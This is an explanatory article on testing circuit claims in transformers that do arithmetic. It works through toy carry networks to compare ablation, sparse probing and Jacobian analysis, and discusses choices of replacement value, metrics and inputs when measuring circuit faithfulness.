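# Causal Ablation, Sparse Probing and Jacobian Analysis as Tests of Circuit Claims in Arithmetic Transformers

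## Background: circuit claims and transformers that do arithmetic

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training adjusts its numerical parameters until it gives good answers, but nobody writes down the procedure it uses to reach them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the network's internals. Their findings are often circuit claims, which attribute a particular behaviour to a particular subset of the network's parts and sometimes describe the algorithm those parts carry out.

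Some of the most detailed circuit claims concern arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and concluded that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) concluded that small two-layer models add the digits of each column mostly in the first layer and carry the one in the second. Researchers can check such claims by disabling the parts in question (ablation), trying to read a quantity off a few of them (sparse probing), or measuring how the output responds to tiny changes (Jacobian analysis). These methods measure different things, so they can support different conclusions about the same part of a network.

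### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens: pieces of text such as a word, a digit or a plus sign. It first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, which in Nanda and colleagues' model is a list of 128 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this picture standard. For one layer it comes to:

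stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads produce the attention output by moving information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, forms a weighted average of vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. In the prompt "47+85=", a head at the equals sign could bring in information about the 7 and the 5. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each makes its own addition.

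The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, determines how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each possible output token. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

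Nanda and colleagues' model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the answer comes from the logits at the equals sign. The model omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers that slightly complicates the picture of components simply adding their outputs together.

Because the structure is additive, a researcher can easily delete what one head or neuron adds and let the rest of the computation run. Deciding what counts as one piece is harder. A neuron is a natural candidate because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Individual entries in the residual stream are not natural candidates, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Information in the stream may therefore lie along a direction, which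 is a weighted combination of many entries. Here, "unit" means anything a researcher tests as one piece: a neuron, a head, a direction, a frequency or a connection.

### What a circuit is

A transformer can be represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flows of information between them as arrows. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subset of these nodes and arrows that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also requires at least one path through the circuit from input to output.

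The definition leaves several choices to the researcher. In the notation of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a node may stand for a neuron, an attention head or something else, depending on how finely the researcher divides the network. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit that a search finds also depends on which activations the researcher intervenes on and how they score the result. Two teams can therefore report different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model without either having made a mistake.

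*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats an explanation as a circuit together with a mapping from the states of its parts to the variables of an algorithm, so a list of parts alone is not enough. For a model that adds, the mapping might assign "carry a one" to high activation in a certain neuron and "carry nothing" to low activation. Someone could accept the circuit but reject this mapping.

### Why researchers use arithmetic

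Darade and Thorat (2026) give the main reason in *Represented Is Not Computed*. The relations a model must handle in ordinary language are rarely precise enough for anyone to write down a candidate for its internal algorithm. In arithmetic, researchers can compute the correct answer to every question and the intermediate quantities of any proposed method. They can then label each input with the value a quantity should have and look for that value in the network.

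Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 150 − 113 = 37. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and a researcher can check them all without missing any rare cases. Nanda and colleagues trained their model on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

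Column addition is the method taught in school. To add 47 and 85, start on the right: 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1. Then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which gives 132. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, write the two basic quantities of this method out explicitly. For a pair of digits *D* and *D′* in one column:

digit sum = (*D* + *D′*) mod 10

carry = 1 if *D* + *D′* ≥ 10, otherwise 0

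These two are enough unless a column's digits add up to exactly nine. Such a column produces a carry only if it receives one, so a single carry on the right can pass through a whole run of such columns. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the units column (5 + 8) produces a carry that passes through both other columns and determines the leading 1. This is awkward for a transformer that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit it produces depends on the last digits of the input. An earlier one-layer model that Quirke and colleagues describe answered 0901 to 555 + 446 instead of 1001, carrying the 1 into the tens column but not into the hundreds.

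The number of possible questions grows quickly with the length of the numbers. There are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so Quirke and colleagues tested each of their models on a sample of one million. Long cascades are rare in a random sample, but researchers who know that cascades are the hard case can add them deliberately.

We can know the correct function without knowing which algorithm a model has learned to compute it. Quirke and colleagues warn that a model may use a different valid method from the one a person would write. For addition modulo 113, the obvious method is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more, but Nanda and colleagues found that their model used sines and cosines instead.

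### Three strengths of claim

Suppose a model does column addition, and one of its neurons tends to be active when the units column produces a carry. We could make at least three claims about this neuron.

The weakest claim is that it *encodes* the carry, meaning that one can predict the carry well from its activation alone. A neuron whose activation simply rises with the sum of the two digits would qualify, since a cut-off at ten separates carries from non-carries perfectly. It would qualify even if nothing later in the network responded to it.

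A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the neuron to produce its answer, so that changing the neuron's activation changes the answer. But showing that the model uses the neuron does not show what information the neuron provides, since later layers might depend on it for a constant offset that has nothing to do with carrying.

The strongest claim is that the neuron *takes part in a stated algorithm*. For column addition, the neuron would have to hold the carry, and later parts of the network would have to use it as such, adding one to the next column when the neuron is active and nothing when it is not. Changing the neuron must therefore change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts, not just in any way.

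Darade and Thorat found a clear case in which a transformer encoded a quantity at one token but its output positions did not use the quantity from there. They trained transformers to report one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, with *D* giving the position of the digit. The textbook formula divides *N* by *B* to the power *D*, rounds down to get a quotient, and takes the remainder when that quotient is divided by *B*. A linear regression recovered the quotient from the residual stream at the token for *D* with an *R*² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then replaced what the output positions receive from that token with the corresponding information from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed, although the quotient had. If it differed only in *D*, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The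 output positions were therefore taking only *D* from that token. The experiment covers one route through the network and does not show how the output positions combine their inputs.

Published work does not always distinguish between these claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Between 47% and 54% of the claims, depending on the coding rules, could be read as stronger than the method supports. Language models did most of the rating, and humans checked part of it, so the figure is rough. In a typical mismatch, a paper showed that an intervention changed the model's behaviour, then presented the finding as "the circuit", as if no other circuit could do the same job. Many researchers use "encodes" in the weak sense above, but Joshi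 and colleagues class it with "computes" as a word that asserts a mechanism.

### The methods in brief

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value, and measures the change in the model's behaviour. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which erases the differences between inputs but keeps the typical level. The effect is the model's score on the normal run minus its score on the ablated run, using a score such as accuracy or the logit of the correct answer. Ablation most directly tests whether the model uses the unit. Ablating a whole circuit tests whether the circuit is necessary (the knockout test), and ablating everything outside it tests whether the circuit is sufficient (the keep-only test).

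Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a type of patching, because both substitute one activation for another, and some papers therefore write "zero-patching" or "mean-patching". Like ablation, patching mainly tests whether the model uses a component, but it can also give some evidence about the algorithm. For example, suppose the supposed carry neuron's activation is copied from a run on 41 + 85, which has no carry from the units column, into a run on 47 + 85. If the neuron holds only the carry, the units digit should stay at 2 and the tens column should lose its extra one, so the model should answer 122. Neither sum equals 122 (the correct answers are 126 and 132), so if the model reliably gave that answer, it would be hard to explain without something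 like the proposed algorithm.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a quantity from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a small number *k* of units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used *k* as low as 1 to find single neurons that track a given property of the input. This limit singles out particular neurons and leaves the probe little capacity to memorise incidental correlations. Sparse probing tests whether the activations encode a quantity, but it cannot show by itself that the model uses what the probe finds, because it does not change the model's computation.

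The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of one set of quantities in the network with respect to another. Each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes very slightly. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), for example, computes Jacobians in a transformer that adds modulo 113, to measure how a two-number readout at one frequency responds to the 128 entries of the residual stream at the first input. Jacobian analysis is most directly evidence about use, but only very close to a given input. Joshi and colleagues caution that sensitivity at one input does not establish importance across inputs. In the models that Quirke and colleagues examined, for example, the output of the component that works the carry into the answer jumps at a threshold and is nearly flat on either side. On the flat parts the derivative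 is close to zero, even for a unit whose removal would make the answer wrong.

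## One carry circuit examined by all three methods

The differences between the methods are easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network below takes two units digits, each from 0 to 9, and outputs whether they produce a carry. Because we choose its weights ourselves, we know what every neuron does before we test it.

Let *s* be the sum of the two digits. The network has three hidden units, and two of them use the function ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which turns negative numbers into zero:

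h₁ = ReLU(*s* − 9)

h₂ = ReLU(*s* − 10)

h₃ = *s*

The network computes *c* = h₁ − h₂ and reports a carry when *c* exceeds 0.5. It makes no use of h₃.

Subtracting one shifted ReLU from another is a known way to build a step. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024) gives the general formula as ReLU(*x*/ε + 1) − ReLU(*x*/ε), and setting *x* = *s* − 10 and ε = 1 gives our *c*. The first unit starts to rise at *s* = 9 and the second at *s* = 10. After that, both rise at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1.

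| *s* | Number of pairs | h₁ | h₂ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 17 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

A carry occurs in 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 of the 100 pairs, and the intact network gets all 100 right. A network that always output "no carry" would get 55 right, so the baseline accuracy is 55%.

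### Probing

The simplest sparse probe uses one unit (*k* = 1) and predicts a carry whenever that unit's activation is above a single cut-off. We have all 100 pairs, so we can pick the cut-off that classifies the most pairs correctly.

A cut-off of 0.5 on h₁ scores 100%, because h₁ is 0 on every pair without a carry and at least 1 on every pair with one. A cut-off of 9.5 on h₃ also scores 100%. A cut-off of 0.5 on h₂ scores 91%, because it misses the nine pairs that sum to ten, where h₂ is still 0. Raising this cut-off misses more carries, and lowering it below zero predicts a carry for every pair, which scores 45%.

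The unused unit h₃ therefore has as high a probe score as h₁, and both score higher than h₂, even though *c* depends on h₂. Unit h₃ does encode the carry, along with the exact sum, which can't be recovered from h₁ for sums below ten. If the network also had to output the units digit, it could use h₃ to do so, since the digit equals *s* − 10*c*. The probe's scores would be the same whether or not the network used h₃.

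### Ablation

After each ablation we recompute *c* on all 100 pairs and count the correct answers. Mean ablation first needs each unit's average, which comes from multiplying each value by the number of pairs that produce it:

mean of h₁ = (9×1 + 8×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 + 5×5 + 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 + 1×9) / 100 = 1.65

mean of h₂ = (8×1 + 7×2 + 6×3 + 5×4 + 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8) / 100 = 1.20

The mean of h₃ is 9. The results are:

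| Replacement | *c* becomes | Sums reported as a carry | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ set to 0 | −h₂ | none | 55 |
| h₂ set to 0 | h₁ | 10 to 18 | 55 + 45 = 100 |
| h₃ set to 0 | h₁ − h₂ | 10 to 18 | 100 |
| h₁ set to 1.65 | 1.65 − h₂ | 0 to 11 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| h₂ set to 1.20 | h₁ − 1.20 | 11 to 18 | 55 + 36 = 91 |
| h₃ set to 9 | h₁ − h₂ | 10 to 18 | 100 |

Ablation settles whether the network needs h₃, which the probe could not. It also shows that the network needs h₁, but lost information cannot fully explain the 17% accuracy. A network with no information about the digits could still score 55% by always answering "no carry". With h₁ fixed at 1.65, *c* stays above 0.5 until h₂ reaches 2, at a sum of 12. The network therefore reports a carry for sums below 12 and no carry for the rest, which is almost the reverse of the correct answers.

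The intact network never produces h₁ = 1.65 together with h₂ = 0. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats a similar example from Neel Nanda, in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where they never are. In our network, replacing both h₁ and h₂ by their means gives *c* = 1.65 − 1.20 = 0.45 on every pair. The answer is then always "no carry", and accuracy rises from 17% to 55%, although we have ablated more of the circuit.

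Zeroing h₂ changes *c* but not the network's accuracy, so h₂ looks as useless as h₃ when judged by accuracy alone. For a pair with *s* = 15, h₁ is 6 and h₂ is 5, so *c* is normally 1. Zeroing h₂ raises *c* to 6, but the network still outputs a carry because 6 is also above 0.5. Averaged over the 45 carry pairs, *c* rises from 1 to 165/45, or about 3.7. If we counted an answer as correct only when *c* was exactly its intended value of 0 or 1, zeroing h₂ would lower the score to 64%.

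That stricter score would be the right one if a later part of the network added *c* directly to the tens column. For 47 + 88, the units digits sum to 15, so the tens column should come to 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. Without h₂ it would come to 4 + 8 + 6 = 18, and the answer would be 185 instead of 135. h₂ holds the carry at 1, and a metric based only on the thresholded answer cannot detect this.

So whether h₂ belongs to "the carry circuit" depends on which behaviour the claim is about. In a keep-only test scored on the reported answer, we can zero both h₂ and h₃ and still get 100%, so h₁ is sufficient for that behaviour. But h₁ alone is not sufficient to produce the correct value of *c*.

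### The Jacobian

Since *c* = h₁ − h₂, its partial derivatives with respect to the three hidden units are

∂*c*/∂h₁ = 1, ∂*c*/∂h₂ = −1, ∂*c*/∂h₃ = 0

and they are the same for every pair of digits. This is the wiring of the last step: h₁ pushes *c* up, h₂ pushes it down, and h₃ has no connection to it. The Jacobian picks out h₂, which zero ablation missed when we scored it by accuracy, and nobody had to choose a replacement value.

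Jacobian analysis is less informative about importance. The derivatives for h₁ and h₂ are equal in size, yet zeroing h₁ makes 45 answers wrong and zeroing h₂ makes none wrong. We also had to differentiate *c* rather than the final yes-or-no output, which is flat on either side of its threshold and so has a derivative of zero on all 100 pairs.

The derivative with respect to the sum is less tidy. By the chain rule,

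d*c*/d*s* = ReLU′(*s* − 9) − ReLU′(*s* − 10)

The slope of ReLU, written ReLU′, is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. At exactly zero the function has a kink and no true derivative, so software has to pick a number. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, point out that any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible, and that TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, three widely used machine-learning libraries, all take 0. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives the rule behind this choice: at a kink in a convex function, take the smallest of the permitted slopes. With that convention:

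| *s* | ReLU′(*s* − 9) | ReLU′(*s* − 10) | d*c*/d*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 (at the kink) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 (at the kink) | 1 |
| 11 to 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The derivative is therefore zero on 91 of the 100 pairs, even though *c* depends only on *s*. At *s* = 15, changing the sum to 5 would alter *c*, but the derivative is zero because a tiny change would not. This effect is known as saturation.

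Even the single 1 in the table depends on the convention. If the software took the slope at zero to be 1, then *s* = 9 would get 1 − 0 = 1 and *s* = 10 would get 1 − 1 = 0. The true slope is 1 only when *s* is strictly between 9 and 10, and no two digits have a sum in that range.

The computed derivative also depends on how the program is written, because automatic differentiation, which these libraries use to compute derivatives, works on programs and not on mathematical functions. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) demonstrates this with a small experiment. The formula ReLU(−*t*) + *t* equals ReLU(*t*) for every *t*, but TensorFlow gave its slope at zero as 1, not 0. If we wrote h₂ in this form and left h₁ alone, the computed derivative of *c* would be zero at all the integers, including 10, even though every activation and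 every answer would stay the same.

Our example hits kinks constantly because its inputs are whole numbers. In theory, a network with ordinary decimal weights should almost never hit one. Bertoin and colleagues checked this by drawing 1,000 random sets of weights for a network that classifies images of digits. At 32-bit precision, the default in PyTorch, choosing 1 instead of 0 as the derivative at a kink changed some computed gradient in 40% of the draws, though only for rare batches of images. At 64-bit precision, it changed none.

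One derivative per unit also doesn't show what the unit holds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One hidden unit holds 3 + 4, another holds 5 + 2, and the output adds the two. The output's derivative with respect to each unit is 1. Integrated gradients, a method that averages derivatives between a baseline and the actual input, gives both units a score of 7. Neither measure distinguishes the unit that adds the first two inputs from the one that adds the last two. We could tell them apart here with a second Jacobian, of the hidden units with respect to the four inputs, because its rows are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

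### Adding a redundant copy

Now suppose the network contains two identical copies of the carry circuit, with outputs *c*_A and *c*_B, and computes

*c* = max(*c*_A, *c*_B)

Each output is either 0 or 1, so their maximum is a logical OR. If we remove copy A by setting *c*_A to 0, a pair with a carry gives max(0, 1) = 1 and a pair without one gives max(0, 0) = 0, so every answer is still correct. A more sensitive metric would not detect the removal this time, because *c* is the same as before for every pair. The same is true if we remove only copy B. If we remove both, *c* is always 0 and accuracy falls to 55%.

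A researcher who tests one copy at a time would conclude that neither matters. Mueller connects this to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time, though either alone would have broken it. If a cause must be something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock broke the bottle, which seems wrong.

Circuit searches can go wrong in the same way. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement of two identical paths joined by an OR. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's answers will tend to keep one path and discard the other. In our example, the resulting circuit would pass the keep-only test with 100% but fail the knockout test, because the model would still score 100% without it.

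Testing combinations of units would find both copies, but the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model make 130,816 pairs, before counting larger combinations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest patching in the other direction as well, which takes fewer experiments. As well as removing *c*_A from a run with a carry, one can copy it from a run with a carry, such as 7 + 5, into one without, such as 1 + 5. Then *c* becomes max(1, 0) = 1 and the network wrongly produces a carry for 1 + 5. The same test works for copy B, so two experiments find both. Neither direction is enough for every circuit, because with a logical AND, removing either input has an effect but inserting only one has none.

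It is unclear how often trained models contain redundancy this exact. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that parallel components usually add their effects. If our network computed *c*_A + *c*_B instead of the maximum, removing one copy would reduce *c* from 2 to 1 on every carry pair. This change would be easy to see in *c*, although the reported answer would stay the same. Trained models do show self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one.

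A probe would score 100% on either copy. The Jacobian again depends on how the program computes the maximum. The two copies are always equal, and at a tie PyTorch's maximum function gives each input a derivative of 0.5, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*. Both copies then appear in the Jacobian. But a network made of ReLUs might compute the same maximum as *c*_B + ReLU(*c*_A − *c*_B). The input to that ReLU is 0 on all 100 pairs, and the derivative of ReLU at 0 is usually set to 0. The derivative of the maximum is then 0 for copy A and 1 for copy B, so copy A does not appear in the Jacobian.

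### A unit that encodes *i* + *j* and has no effect

In the carry network, h₃ fairly obviously played no causal role, since it only repeated the sum. Geiger and colleagues construct a case where a unit's role is easier to mistake. Their network adds three digits *i*, *j* and *k*. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the natural hypothesis is that one unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and the output combines them.

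The network takes the three digits as the vector **x** = (*i*, *j*, *k*) and has three hidden units with these weights:

| Hidden unit | Weights on *i*, *j*, *k* | Value | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x**W₁ | 1, 1, 0 | *i* + *j* | 0 |
| **x**W₂ | 1, 1, 1 | *i* + *j* + *k* | 1 |
| **x**W₃ | 0, 0, 1 | *k* | 0 |

Probing supports the hypothesis as strongly as it can, even though the second unit does the whole addition and the first and third units have output weights of zero. The first unit equals *i* + *j* on every input and the third equals *k*, so the probe needs no training. The network's answers are also all correct. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Zeroing the first unit leaves the output at 6, and the derivative of the output with respect to that unit is zero everywhere.

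Geiger and colleagues propose testing such hypotheses by activation patching, which they call an interchange intervention. One such test copies the first unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the network computed its output by adding *k* to the *i* + *j* in that unit, the output would now be 9 + 3 = 12, but it is still 6. A network that used the hypothesised algorithm would have to give the corresponding sum for every choice of the two inputs.

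## How an ablation experiment is designed

Let *u* be the unit under test and *F* a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy. Then

effect of ablating *u* = *F*(model) − *F*(model without *u*)

The main difficulty is deciding what "without *u*" should mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two made exactly the same choices.

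Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from a circuit that does no arithmetic, but the same choices arise when studying circuits that add numbers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. The circuit they proposed for this task, called the name circuit here, has 26 heads.

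### The unit

After deciding how finely to divide the model, a researcher chooses whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component. This has many side effects in a transformer, because all later components take their input from the same residual stream. Ablating an edge changes only what one chosen component receives from another.

Suppose a head copies the two units digits to the equals sign, where one MLP uses them to compute the carry and another to compute the last digit of the answer. Ablating the head would disrupt both calculations, while ablating only the edge from the head to the MLP that computes the carry would disrupt just the carry. Single paths from input to output can also be ablated, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this is often impractical.

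Token position matters too, since a head may have one function at the equals sign and a different one elsewhere. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation to the claim by ablating whichever edges or positions the claim names. In the original test of the name circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, although they had described the circuit in terms of edges.

### The replacement value

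Deleting a unit's output still leaves later components with some number as input, even if the number is zero. The main options are:

| Replacement | Value used | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All information, and the unit's typical level | Nothing of the unit's own |
| Mean | The average over a reference set of inputs | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
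| Resampled | The value on another input, drawn at random | The link between the unit and the current input | The unit's usual range of values |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched input that differs in the relevant respect | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever the two inputs share |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | All information about the current input | A level that suits the rest of the network |

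Zero has no special meaning for most units. Later components may rely on a unit's average activation as a fixed offset, and zeroing the unit removes that offset too. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead.

A mean retains information that all the averaged inputs share. Every sentence in the name task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, if every addition problem in the reference set had a carry, the mean would preserve the carry information that the researcher meant to remove.

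The choice of ablation method can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One of its edges supplies only the position numbers, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys those numbers, but can be left out under resampling, which replaces them with identical ones. Three algorithms that search for circuits by resampling had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define it.

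Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that the model needs, which is the thing the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the rest of the network, either by supplying information that belongs to a different input or by creating a combination of activations that never occurs normally. Their remedy is to use the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss:

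optimal constant = the *a* that minimises E[*L*(*M*(*x*; *u* = *a*), *M*(*x*))]

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on input *x*, *M*(*x*; *u* = *a*) is its output with the unit fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between the two. E is the average over the task's inputs. No formula gives the best *a*, so Li and Janson start from the unit's mean value and improve it by gradient descent.

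No replacement that ignores the current input does less damage on average than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its expected loss is the average of those constants' losses, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. For h₁ in the carry network, accuracy falls to 17% under mean ablation, to about 42% under resampling, and to 55% with the best constants.

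Optimal ablation also causes much less loss than the other methods in a real model, GPT-2 small. On the name task, for the median head or MLP, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. Under Li and Janson's definitions, the remaining loss from each of the other three methods is spoofing.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling instead of zero or mean ablation. Resampling replaces a component's value with its value from another input. If the component carries no information relevant to the task, using the value from any other input should not hurt performance. The network also still receives the kind of values it normally gets, whereas zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model, in which the component never varies.

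The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they apply to different questions. Spoofing is a fair test of the claim that a component is irrelevant, since misleading values from an irrelevant component should not affect the model's output. But spoofing overstates how much the model depends on a component's information. Optimal ablation also has a weakness when it covers everything outside a circuit. The researcher tunes many constants together to make the circuit succeed, so a good score shows that the circuit can do the task with those constants in place, but not that it does so in a normal run.

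### The set to remove

The set can be the circuit itself (the knockout test) or everything outside it (the keep-only test). Researchers usually report the keep-only result as faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use this form:

faithfulness = (*F*(circuit alone) − *F*(empty circuit)) / (*F*(whole model) − *F*(empty circuit))

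A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated model. The score therefore depends on the fully ablated model's accuracy. If the circuit answers 91% of carry questions correctly, the whole model 100% and the fully ablated model 55%, faithfulness is (91 − 55)/(100 − 55), or 0.8.

Wang and colleagues did not use a baseline when they calculated how much of the model's score their circuit recovered. The score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence. It averaged 3.56 for the whole model and was 0.46 lower for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score.

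Neither test is enough alone. A circuit can pass the keep-only test but fail the knockout test, as the duplicated carry circuit showed. The digit embeddings pass the knockout test but fail the keep-only test, because a model cannot add without them but also cannot add with them alone. The entire model passes both tests, so researchers also need a way to rule out circuits that are too big.

Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria for this reason. A circuit *C* is *complete* if it includes everything the model *M* uses for the task. To test this, choose some subset *K* of the circuit, remove it from both the circuit and the whole model, and compare the scores:

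|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*

When *K* is empty, this is the faithfulness comparison. When *K* is the whole circuit, the comparison is between an empty circuit and the model without the circuit, which is the knockout test. The subsets in between can expose backup components that the circuit leaves out. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody tests them all. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual shortcut as ablating components of the circuit at random. The name circuit did better than a simpler alternative but failed the hardest tests Wang and colleagues tried.

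A circuit is *minimal* if it contains nothing irrelevant. Removing one component at a time would miss some relevant heads, because some heads in the name circuit take over only when others are missing. Wang and colleagues therefore keep a component if removing it changes the score once some other set of components is gone.

### The metric

Accuracy doesn't change if the top answer stays the same, as with h₂ in the carry network, so many researchers use logit differences. The result then also depends on how they are averaged. Suppose the whole model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences before dividing, the circuit recovers 2/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

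Wang and colleagues averaged first, but Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit scores substantially higher with the other order. When they varied the ablation itself, ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating nodes. Resampling gave lower scores than using means, although this difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. Across these variations, the circuit that had scored 87% could score below 0% or above 100%.

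The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. This is no better than 100%, because it means the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the whole model's output does. The ablation has therefore removed something that normally weakens this effect.

An average can also hide failures on individual prompts. Even with the method fixed, Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores are possible when the whole model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero. When scores are averaged, prompts where the circuit overshoots therefore offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues advise reporting the worst case along with the average.

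### The inputs

A faithfulness score applies only to the inputs used to measure it. To test how much this matters, Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two unrelated tasks. One was addition, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =", and the other was recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. They ranked the model's edges by a gradient-based estimate of their ablation effects and kept the top 5%.

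| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed inputs scores at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. But it is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, with only 2% of its edges appearing in neither. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

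A circuit found on one version of a task may not stay faithful on another. Rai and colleagues tested this by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks. Among 136 pairs of versions across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. Only five pairs involved addition, all in the Llama model. Circuits transferred in both directions in three of them and in one direction in the other two, but five pairs are too few to show how general addition circuits tend to be.

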